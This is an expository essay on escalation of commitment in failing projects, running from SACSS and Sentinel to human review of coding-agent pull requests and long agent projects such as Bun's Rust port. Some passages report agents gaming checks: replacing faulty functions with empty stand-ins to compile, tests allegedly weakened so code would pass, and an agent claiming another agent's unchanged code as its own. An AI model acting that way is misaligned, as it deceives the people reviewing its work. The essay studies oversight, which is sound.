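The State Auditor puts much of the blame on the federal deadline, which explains why officials were in a hurry but doesn't justify approving the system. It was reasonable for officials to consider the penalties for missing the deadline, because those were a future cost. The Los Angeles Times put the potential penalties at $4 billion, though Flynn told legislators that large penalties were extremely unlikely. But the law required a working system that the federal government had certified. Installing one that had failed its acceptance test brought California little closer to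 that, and the state missed the deadline anyway.

Flynn later said he had waited partly because a third of the counties (about 19 of 58) had the system running. Government Technology reports that fewer than a dozen were using it. Some counties had installed the system and then stopped using it, which may explain the difference. Protecting the counties that still relied on it was a legitimate concern, but the state could end the project without switching off their software. After the cancellation, the state planned to keep paying Lockheed to maintain SACSS for them.

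Replacing the system was also expensive. In 2003, the state chose a group led by IBM to build a permanent replacement for $801 million, according to a later report by the California State Auditor. That was far more than the highest estimate for SACSS, $345 million, although the two systems may have differed greatly. An official who looked only at future costs might therefore have preferred to repair SACSS, if it could be repaired. Logicon's doubts about that should have mattered more than the money already spent.

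A cheaper stopgap was available. The California State Auditor's *Automated Child Support System* (1998) reports that the state chose four existing county systems to link until it had a permanent one. It also reports that the failure cost taxpayers more than $111 million. Officials might have turned to the county systems sooner if the federal government had not insisted on a single statewide system.

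Denver's new airport shows how much a substitute can help in getting out of a failing project. In April 1994, a public test of its automated baggage system left clothes and other belongings lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb first said the airport wouldn't open until the system worked. He eventually abandoned most of it, and the airport opened the following February with staff moving most of the bags by tug and cart. MIT Sloan Management Review lists four phases of getting out of a failing project: recognising the problem, re-examining the original choice, finding an alternative and carrying out the exit.

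Changing who was in charge did not fix SACSS, which still had serious problems after the data center took over. Much the same happened with Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's planned electronic system for settling share trades. Peter Rawlins inherited the project when he became chief executive in 1989. By his own account, he doubted it from the start but let it continue because the budget and monitoring committees were already in place and everyone else seemed happy.

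In August 1991, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand reviewed Taurus and judged that it was still feasible but would be a year late. Rawlins recalled that a Coopers partner was already overseeing the project full-time, so the review was hardly independent. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993, after spending over £80 million. Rawlins had no earlier decision of his own to defend, so self-justification can't easily explain why he waited. A newcomer who sees the problem may still lack the confidence or support to act on it.

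### When decision-makers disregard a warning

Researchers call it the *deaf effect* when decision-makers disregard a warning about a project. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) studied it in a laboratory experiment about a troubled IT project. Participants tended to ignore bad news if reporting it wasn't the person's job or the person didn't seem credible. They saw such warnings as less relevant and the project as less risky, which accounted for at least part of the effect. In an earlier role-playing experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, people were also willing to pull back when they considered the message relevant.

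In California, the quality-assurance contractors' job was to warn the state, so having the right job was clearly not enough. The messenger's relationship with decision-makers may also matter. Keil, Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) proposed that decision-makers are more likely to listen to a messenger they see as a partner than to one they see as an opponent.

Discounting a warning can be reasonable when the reviewer also warns about many sound projects. Suppose that 30% of projects will fail, and that a reviewer warns about 90% of those and 60% of the sound ones. A warning then raises the chance of failure only from 30% to 39%. If the reviewer warned about just 10% of sound projects, a warning would raise it to 79%. Warnings from an automated reviewer that raises dozens of objections at every handoff are similarly uninformative, and people will learn to ignore them even when they are right.

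The 1,400 problems Logicon reported are hard to interpret for the same reason. Large projects always have defects, and Lockheed argued that SACSS had far fewer than was normal in the industry. Logicon's doubt that the problems could ever be solved was more useful, because it helped officials choose between repairing the system and ending the project.

Making reviewers more credible would probably help, but decision-makers could still do nothing about a warning they believed.

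### A law that ends programmes by default

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 attaches consequences to one kind of bad news, a rise in what each unit of a major weapon costs. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds:

| Type of breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
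| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Either increase is enough. The original baseline matters because the Pentagon can revise the current one. A programme whose cost rose by 14% after each revision would never breach its current baseline, but after four rounds its cost would be 69% above the original baseline.

The Pentagon must report either type of breach to Congress. After a critical breach, it has 60 days to certify the programme and explain what caused the increase, or else to announce that the programme is ending. To certify it, the Defense Secretary must confirm that:

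- the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide an acceptable capability at lower cost;
- the Pentagon's cost-assessment office considers the new estimate reasonable;
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control further cost growth.

The size of an overrun doesn't determine whether a programme should end. Suppose a weapon was going to cost $10 billion and will now cost $16 billion, while a suitable alternative would cost $12 billion from scratch. If the Pentagon has spent $7 billion, finishing costs another $9 billion and is the better choice. If it has spent only $2 billion, finishing costs another $14 billion and the alternative is better. The overrun is 60% in both cases, so the law triggers the same review.

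Some breaches don't mean that a programme is going badly. Suppose developing a weapon costs $10 billion and each copy costs another $100 million. If the Pentagon buys 100, the average cost is $200 million. If it cuts the order to 60, the average rises by a third to about $267 million, which is a critical breach although nobody has spent more than planned. The Congressional Research Service confirms that smaller orders directly caused some breaches.

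The Pentagon counted 24 breaches, 12 of them critical, over the ten years beginning in 2012. That is 2.4 a year, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years beginning in 1997. Better cost control may explain the drop, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) mentions another possibility, that managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach. Managers who do this are behaving like the loan officers who resisted downgrading their borrowers.

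Programmes do sometimes end this way. In 2008, the Pentagon declined to certify the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. But the Congressional Research Service's 2025 count of critical breaches doesn't separate those that led to termination from those that led to certification, so we can't tell from it how often a breach ends in termination.

The law also tends to apply late in a programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 40% of the earlier breaches it analysed came after the decision to start production. By then, GAO notes, a programme has fewer options for restructuring. More than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came during production.

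### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that the Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which is more than 50 years old. Its expected cost had risen from about $77.7 billion to about $160 billion when the Pentagon declared a critical breach in January 2024, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Building the silos and launch control centres accounted for much of the increase.

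In July 2024, the Pentagon decided that Sentinel was too important to national security to cancel. It told the Air Force to restructure the programme and revoked "Milestone B", the 2020 approval that had allowed full development to begin. The restructured programme was estimated to cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the original plan. The Pentagon's decision was like a reviewer sending an agent's work back instead of approving it or ending the project.

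The restructuring was still under way in 2026. Officials said they expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and the first operational capability in the early 2030s (U.S. Air Force, *Delivering deterrence*, 2026). The general in charge told senators that a new cost estimate would be ready in the summer (Defense Daily, *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*). The figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026).

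Technical progress has been mixed. A GAO report from February found that software was behind schedule and that the first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028 (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, 2026). By September, the Air Force had stacked an inert missile and was planning the first flight tests for 2027 (Stassis, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026).

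Sunk costs are not a very convincing explanation for the 2024 decision, because the programme was still in development and most of the expensive construction lay ahead. Nearness to completion is even less convincing, since the missile was years from entering service. Past spending may have had some influence, but the Pentagon was choosing to take on very large future costs.

A lack of alternatives is more plausible. The Minuteman III is well past its expected service life, and the Pentagon considered a replacement essential. Yet GAO reported that the old missiles might have to stay in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO warned that parts for test flights could become hard to get, but if the missiles can last that long, the Pentagon had time to consider alternatives to Sentinel.

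Political interest probably matters too, though there is no direct evidence that it decided this case. The programme will replace more than 600 facilities across five states, so many people have a stake in keeping it going. The department that wants the missile also decides whether to certify the programme. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that the Defense Secretary can save a programme after a critical breach no matter how large its overruns are.

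The Pentagon may have been right. That depends on how much a new land-based missile is worth, and people who agree on its cost can still disagree about that. The cost estimate is easier to check. If the new estimate is far above $140.9 billion, the Pentagon used too low a price when it compared Sentinel with its alternatives in 2024.

A single case can't show whether sunk costs influence certification in general. A higher certification rate for programmes late in development wouldn't show this either, because it often makes sense to finish them.

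### What a default to stop can do

A default decides the outcome only when nobody acts. Let w be the share of flagged projects that ought to end, K the cost of wrongly continuing one and S the cost of wrongly stopping one. If nobody acts, continuing costs w × K on average and stopping costs (1 − w) × S. Stopping is the better default when

w / (1 − w) > S / K

Suppose pausing a sound agent project overnight costs $100 and letting a flawed one continue costs $1,000. Pausing is then the better default if more than about 9% of flagged projects are flawed. Stopping by default is easier to justify for agents than for weapons programmes, because pausing an agent is much easier to reverse than cancelling a weapon.

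The Pentagon does act after a critical breach. If it always certified the programme, termination by default would never happen, but the law would still force officials to decide and give reasons. Sentinel's breach led to a new plan and the loss of an earlier approval.

California had no such rule for SACSS. If the Assembly committee had set a 60-day limit when it asked its question in April 1997, Flynn might well have certified the project, citing the federal deadline and the counties already using the system. But under a test like the Pentagon's, he would also have had to confirm that no cheaper alternative was acceptable, even though several counties already had their own systems.

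An agent project would need a different trigger. A run like the one that produced the $124 music program would have a critical breach after going $31 over budget, while a cheap run with a dangerous flaw would never have one. It would make more sense to stop when the work fails the same important test several times, or when a serious security problem is still open at a late checkpoint.

Agent work would also benefit from an equivalent of the original baseline, because agents and their supervisors can revise a plan as they go. If each of nine handoffs drops 5% of the remaining requirements, no reviewer sees much change from the stage before, but a reviewer at the last handoff who compares the work with the first specification will find 37% of the requirements missing.

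## Human review of pull requests written by coding agents

The largest body of data on people judging the work of AI agents comes from software projects. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that somebody must accept, or *merge*, before it joins a project's main code. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can see who proposed a change, who commented on it and what happened to it. Coding agents now open pull requests there too. Reviewing one is a small checkpoint, since it usually covers a single change rather than a late stage of a long project.

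### Who examines an agent's code

Agarwal and colleagues collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. Each project had received pull requests from both agents and people. The table shows who reviewed the merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

| Humans who took part in the review | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
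| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The most common reviewer of an agent's code is the developer who asked for it. That developer may also be the reviewer most prone to escalation of commitment, because they started the work.

Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on how one classifies the developer using the agent. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of agent pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human ones. The agent figure drops to 25.4% if the agent is only a tool, because the developer is then checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The second is more useful for a study of escalation, because what matters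 is whether the reviewer had a stake in the work before seeing it.

The share of agent pull requests that projects merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, while the rate for pull requests written by people stayed at about 14%. These figures pool all pull requests, so the busiest projects dominate them. In the median project, the rate was close to zero in every month for both agents and people, which suggests that a minority of projects produced most of the fall. Projects also seem to have skipped review selectively. Those that merged some work without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

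Measured review rates can depend as much on which projects are sampled as on how review is defined. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. But in projects that also had pull requests from people, only 28.9% of agent pull requests lacked a review, compared with 34.5% of human ones, and humans took part in reviewing about 30% of each. So the 61.4% probably has more to do with which projects use agents than with how any one project treats their work. It would also include any pull request that somebody read carefully and approved without commenting.

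### Whether reviewers grow laxer

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers instead of projects. They took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

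Agarwal and colleagues describe their own trend as running opposite to this one, but the two can both be true. They measured whether a merged change had any human review, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided once they were reviewing. The periods barely overlap either. Suppose that agents submit 100 flawed changes, and that people at first review half of them and catch 60% of the flaws they could find, which stops 30. Later they review 88 and catch only 40%, which stops 35. Each reviewer has become laxer, yet the project lets fewer flaws through. (These catch rates are invented, and neither group measured how many flaws reviewers caught.)

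Between the first and last tenth of reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is *habituation*, meaning that people inspect less carefully after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that reviewers also wrote less, with the average number of comments on particular lines of code falling from 1.01 to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

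The fall in comments is weaker evidence of declining care than it looks, because reviewers usually write fewer comments when they approve a change. If approvals carried no comments, the other reviews in the first tenth must have averaged 1.40 comments each. Had that average stayed the same, the rise in approvals alone would have lowered the overall average to 0.81, which is almost all of the observed fall. Some approvals do carry comments, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the fall than this. But the fall can't be treated as a separate sign of declining care until somebody compares the number of comments on earlier and later approvals.

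### What reviewers say they do

Practitioners say they review agents' work more strictly than people's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. One question was about a part of the change that the reviewer thought was probably not wrong but could not verify in time. For AI work, 43.9% would block approval until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for human work. Another 5.5% would approve the AI work and note the doubt, compared with 19.8% for human work.

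Under the rejection rule described earlier, these reviewers report acting on a smaller chance of a flaw when an agent wrote the code. That could be reasonable if they think flaws would be harder to deal with later, or that sending the work back is less trouble. They may also be less strict in practice than they report, especially when they are busy. The survey had no question about how their answer would change if the work had already been through eight rounds.

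Respondents also counted different evidence as sufficient for human and AI code. Tests covering the risky behaviour were usually the deciding factor for 41.0% of respondents with human code and 23.8% with AI code. With AI code, 55.2% relied on reasoning through the critical cases themselves. This takes more of a reviewer's time, which matters when the work has to be redone.

### Why projects merge or reject agents' work

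A pull request can be rejected for reasons other than its quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand, reading the comments, test results and later changes to work out why each was merged or rejected.

Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% followed a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer reporting that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had to do with how the project was run: somebody had already made the same change, a newer version had replaced the pull request, or nobody had touched it for a long time. In the remaining 33.1%, the project gave no discernible reason. A separate analysis of 306 rejected fixes, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), found that relevance was the most common problem, followed by poor implementation.

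These projects evidently discard a good deal of agent work, including some with no visible flaws, which is evidence against a *strong* general reluctance to discard it. One Copilot pull request to Microsoft's Aspire project went unmerged after extensive discussion, several revisions and repeated automated tests. But a sunk-cost effect would lead reviewers to approve flawed work, and rejections can't show whether that happened.

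Those errors would be among the 364 merged pull requests. Peralta and colleagues found that 79.1% of these had no visible round of feedback and no corrections by the reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, reviewers added corrections. These interventions mostly concerned missing tests, configuration and local conventions, not the main function of the code. A merge without feedback might mean that the change was good, that the reviewer read it without commenting, or that nobody read it. So few merges followed revision that even a strong tendency for reviewers to give in after several rounds would barely affect the overall merge rate.

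### Stand-ins for accumulated progress

Pull requests record their size, number of revisions, rounds of discussion and time since opening, all of which tend to grow as people invest more in the work. If past investment made reviewers lenient, they would be more willing to approve flawed work as these measures increased.

Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger pull requests met more friction and were less likely to be merged. A sunk-cost effect would appear to do the opposite, but this finding doesn't rule one out. A large change has more places for a mistake and takes longer to understand, and those reasons for rejection could easily outweigh a reluctance to waste the work.

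Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a pull request had waited for a review and whether the reviewer approved it (a correlation of 0.08, which could be due to chance). But waiting time is a poor measure of investment, because nobody puts more effort into a pull request while it sits untouched in a queue.

Each round of discussion takes up a reviewer's time, so the number of rounds is a rough measure of how much the reviewer has invested. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, reports that humans exchanged 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. This finding does not show that the extra discussion changes the verdict.

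Even a clear rise in approvals over successive rounds would be hard to interpret, because reviewers close hopeless pull requests along the way. Suppose 60 of 100 pull requests can be repaired, but only after four rounds of work, and the other 40 are hopeless. In each of the first three rounds, reviewers recognise and close half of the remaining hopeless ones. By the fourth round, 60 repairable and 5 hopeless pull requests remain, so the share worth merging has risen from 60% to 92%. Reviewers should therefore approve far more often in the fourth round, and a researcher who saw only the approval rate might mistake this for reluctance to abandon the work.

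In the closest experiment, as Rahman and colleagues summarise it, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, varying the code's complexity and whether the label credited a human or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The simplest explanation is that mistakes are harder to find in complex code, although it may also have looked as though more work had gone into it.

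None of these studies varies accumulated progress while holding constant the code and the effort needed to redo it. An experimenter could do this fairly easily, because GitHub displays a pull request's history alongside its code. Some reviewers would see a flawed change with one revision from that morning, and others would see the same change after thirty revisions and three weeks of comments from a colleague. The comments would have to reveal nothing about the code's quality, because otherwise the second group would have a good reason to judge it differently.

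### Rival explanations for lax approval

Practitioners in the Agarwal paper most often give overload as the explanation. Agents can write code faster than people can read it, so an engineer with 200 pull requests to review in a short work cycle is, as one source puts it, "skimming, not reading". In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, which is consistent with growing queues.

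General overload should make reviewers more lenient with everybody. But in projects where Yu and colleagues could compare agent and human pull requests, approval of agent ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Something specific to agents must explain the difference, unless tired reviewers chose to save their attention for colleagues' code. This evidence is only moderately strong because it compares monthly averages and does not follow the same reviewers through both kinds of work.

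Polished output could fool even a reviewer who isn't overloaded. Agents write tidy, conventional code even when its logic is wrong, and one practitioner warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Of the 158 people in the survey by Rahman and colleagues who described AI work as harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 26.6% mentioned scale and volume. But polish should mislead people from their first review, so it doesn't readily explain why the same person would approve more over time. If anything, reviewers should learn to look past it with experience.

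Habituation is much harder to distinguish from correct judgement. The agents may have improved, since their developers updated all four of the main ones during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue against this explanation because approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date. They fitted a separate statistical model to each reviewer, using both the number of reviews so far and the date. For any one reviewer, these two rise together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating their effects.

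Experience could also improve the work. People who use an agent for months learn which tasks it does well and how to write instructions for it. If the reviewers were also requesting the changes, as the figures from Agarwal and colleagues suggest is common, their later pull requests might deserve approval more often. Like habituation, this improvement would depend on experience rather than calendar time, but tracking defects after merging could distinguish the two. Rising approval would suggest good judgement if defects per merged change did not increase, and carelessness if they did.

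If sunk costs make reviewers more lenient, their leniency should grow within a project and reset when they start a new one, whereas habituation should carry over between projects. Yu and colleagues ordered each person's reviews by date across all the pull requests they reviewed, so someone's fiftieth review might be of a change that an agent had made ten minutes earlier. The study did not measure how much anyone had invested in the work under review, so its result is not evidence for or against a sunk-cost effect.

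No practitioner quoted in the Agarwal paper describes being reluctant to throw work away, and none of its 17 propositions concerns past investment. This is only weak evidence that the reluctance is absent, because the paper prints a small selection from almost 110,000 extracted quotes and people often don't recognise the influence of sunk costs on themselves. Developers do describe that influence in a different setting. *Sunk Cost*, an entry in an online collection of common mistakes in coding with AI, describes people who keep asking an agent for one more fix although each fix breaks something else. It recommends changing strategy by the third or fourth attempt. The developer in that example keeps rejecting the work, so escalation here means making too many attempts.

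### What is sunk in agent work

The computing bill is the most visible past cost and often the smallest. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, reports a median cost of $2.71 per 100 lines of code that users eventually kept when the agent did nearly all the writing, and $0.92 when the user and agent shared it. At the higher rate, a 5,000-line change costs about $136. A reviewer seems unlikely to approve a dangerous flaw to avoid wasting that amount, unless the work had gone through many rounds that each cost about as much.

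Calendar time is harder to dismiss because a reviewer will naturally expect a replacement to take about as long as the original. With agents, that may be a very bad estimate. If an agent and its reviewers spent three weeks on a component, and most of that time went to waiting for reviews and answering the agent's questions, a second attempt with the answers already written down might take two days.

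The human hours spent guiding the agent are probably the most important sunk cost. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that 25.9% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human work. A reviewer who has spent a day telling the agent what to change has helped make the result they are judging. The review itself adds to the investment, which was not quite the case for any of the bank officers or executives in the earlier sections.

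Some of that effort can be reused. A clear statement of what the code must do, or a test that caught a mistake, is just as useful in a second attempt, but time spent correcting details specific to one version is lost if that version is rejected. A reviewer who is considering rejecting the work should therefore ask which instructions would still apply, and count only the effort of giving the others again.

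There is some evidence that people can abandon work they have already spent time on. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of an AI tool's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an issue with the tool before undoing everything and writing the code himself. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than current ones, which made it easier to give up. The study also can't show how many other developers should have given up but didn't.

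### The argument that cheap regeneration removes the problem

If an agent can rebuild a component overnight for the price of a meal, rejecting the first version seems to waste nothing of value. On this view, reviewers hesitate to reject flawed work only because they still think of code as expensive, and they will stop hesitating once they get used to the lower cost.

The argument is strongest where starting over gives better results than repair. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested coding agents both from scratch and on tasks that another agent had partly completed. Agents continuing earlier work tended to infer what remained to be done from that work rather than from the original request. In one case, the inherited code failed 11 tests that the same agent passed when it started from scratch. Given the inherited code, the agent ran the existing tests, saw them pass and submitted the work after 43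 steps without changing any files, then described the earlier agent's code as its own.

This can make a complete restart the cheaper choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious flaw would cost $200,000. Repairing the existing work costs $4,000 but leaves an 8% chance of a flaw, so the expected total is $20,000. Starting again costs $10,000 and leaves a 2% chance, so the expected total is $14,000. The reviewer should start again, even though repair keeps more of the work and costs less upfront. Salvaging work lowers the cost of rejection only if the flaw isn't in the part the team keeps.

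Users also seem fairly willing to discard what agents write. According to *SWE-chat*, 59.4% of agent-written code survives into the version that users save. The agent itself replaced some of the other 40.6%, but the main loss was code that a person decided not to keep.

The argument is weak because it includes the cost of writing the code but not the cost of reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, points out that tools that make a change cheaper to produce do not necessarily make it cheaper to review. Suppose a proper review of the 5,000-line change takes ten hours, at $100 an hour. Replacing the change then costs $136 for the code and $1,000 for the review, so halving the price of generation would reduce the total by only 6%. A reviewer who hesitates to ask for a new version may be weighing those ten hours correctly.

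When code is easy to produce, there can also be more of it to check. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that the effort saved in writing code may instead go into testing, integration and maintenance. It cites an analysis of about 304,000 sets of AI-written changes that introduced some 485,000 problems. Most were untidy code rather than outright errors, but 24.2% of the problems the researchers tracked remained in the latest version they examined. A team that freely regenerates code without reviewing each version may remove a known flaw but introduce another without noticing.

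In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants preferred to refine an agent's incorrect code rather than abandon it, and they rejected the agent's changes only 10% of the time. This preference might be a sunk-cost effect, but refining is sensible when the mistake is small, and the participants may have had no reason to expect a better second attempt.

Finally, a low price removes only the influences that depend on price. It doesn't reduce the completion effect or a reviewer's reluctance to abandon somebody else's effort. If a colleague has spent two days guiding the agent, for example, rebuilding the code for $136 doesn't recover that time.

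## Two long agent projects judged at the end

Most pull requests are small changes, so they offer little evidence about how reviewers decide whether to accept many days of agent work at once. Two projects from 2026 are closer to that situation. In one, agents translated a widely used program into another programming language in 11 days, and the engineer who started the project accepted the result. In the other, agents spent six days on each of two research questions, and the researchers who supplied the questions rejected both resulting papers.

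### Translating Bun

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The language Rust can catch many such mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines. He isn't neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

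The work went through five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. As a trial, agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. They translated the rest, and at first none of it worked.
4. They fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the code from compiling into a program that could run.
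5. They got Bun's commands working, then repaired the code until Bun's tests passed, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. Typically, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied corrections. The reviewers saw the change without its author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong.

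The project had several false starts, and each time Sumner changed the process and kept most of the work. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unfinished work, so he had the instructions changed and resumed. Later, some agents made the code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. When his preparations for splitting the program into parts proved inadequate, he had agents reorganise the code instead of starting over.

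### The decision to merge

The main requirement was passing Bun's existing test suite, which made almost 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. In the two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after all six platforms had passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

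OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reports that Sumner himself judged the experiment a success and decided on the switch. He had read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. But the change added about a million lines, and getting through them all in 11 days would have meant reading 64 lines a minute without sleep, so he relied heavily on the tests and the agents' reviews. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* advises anyone copying the method to have an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well.

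Sumner seems to have made up his mind before all the tests had passed. Early in the port, he said all the code would very likely be thrown away, according to *Une pull request d'une version Rust de Bun par Claude Code d'Anthropic* (2026). A few days in, with many tests passing, he went from thinking the rewrite was worth trying to intending to merge it. Yet he recalls that he didn't feel the rewrite would actually work until all the Linux tests passed.

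An early intention to accept can bias how someone reads later evidence, as it did in the valve experiment. But the passing tests were also a good reason for Sumner to change his mind, and he didn't merge while 23 test files were still failing. But waiting was fairly cheap. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, an average of $15,000 a day, which is little compared with the harm a serious fault could do to Bun's users. We can't infer from his patience what he would have done if the remaining repairs had needed another six months.

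### Bun after the merge

Sumner treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. In May, he was confident enough to commit to the Rust version but not to release it, which gave the team a second checkpoint.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, agents had copied an operation into a type of check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds but failed for users.

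Another regression began when an agent gave a storage block a temporary size, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary size stayed, and it cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The problem was visible in that line from the day the agent wrote it, but it got through every later stage, including the tests.

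Sumner also reports that the new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Willison (2026) checked a copy of Claude Code in July and found that it already contained the Rust version. This is independent evidence that Anthropic trusted the port in its own product, but it doesn't show that the port has few faults.

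Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted. Both could be true, because a test can be weakened without being skipped or deleted. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that the many "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks, undermine the reason for switching. Sumner says that these blocks make up about 4% of the code and that most are single lines connecting to C or C++.

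In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, describes Sumner's early way of working as fast, with mediocre engineering results. Kelley has an obvious interest in defending his language, but if he is right, a faithful translation would also have carried over old weaknesses. Sumner does mention an error that the agents copied from the Zig code.

By the time of the release decision, going back would have been harder because the project had marked its Zig code for deletion, Claude Code was using the Rust version, and Sumner had publicly promised a release on 7 July. The stable version came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). The team evidently didn't release it just to keep the promised date, though its many new features may also explain the delay. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists another 166 fixed issues in October but doesn't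 say how many came from the port. We can't tell from these figures whether Bun now has fewer serious faults than it would have had in Zig.

### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no fixed score to improve. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables of data less accurate.

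For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and six days, including a one-day extension. Kirgis and colleagues granted the extension after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated below acceptance. The original authors then graded the finished papers as conference submissions.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem without help. The personality paper still scored 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of traits, measures and data poorly justified and saw no practical advantage over an existing method. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying only a few. The detector the agent recommended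 instead closely resembled published ones. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The table traces the main flaws. Its self-review entries refer to the agents' final reviews of their own papers, so some of these flaws may have been apparent earlier.

| Paper | Flaw | When it entered | Warning before the human review |
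|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Hand-picked traits | Experiment design; the agent settled on a method after 5 of a planned 42 hours | Self-review said the chosen traits made the test too easy |
| Personality | Control of a trait measured by counting words typical of the training text | Experiment design | Self-review questioned what the word list measured |
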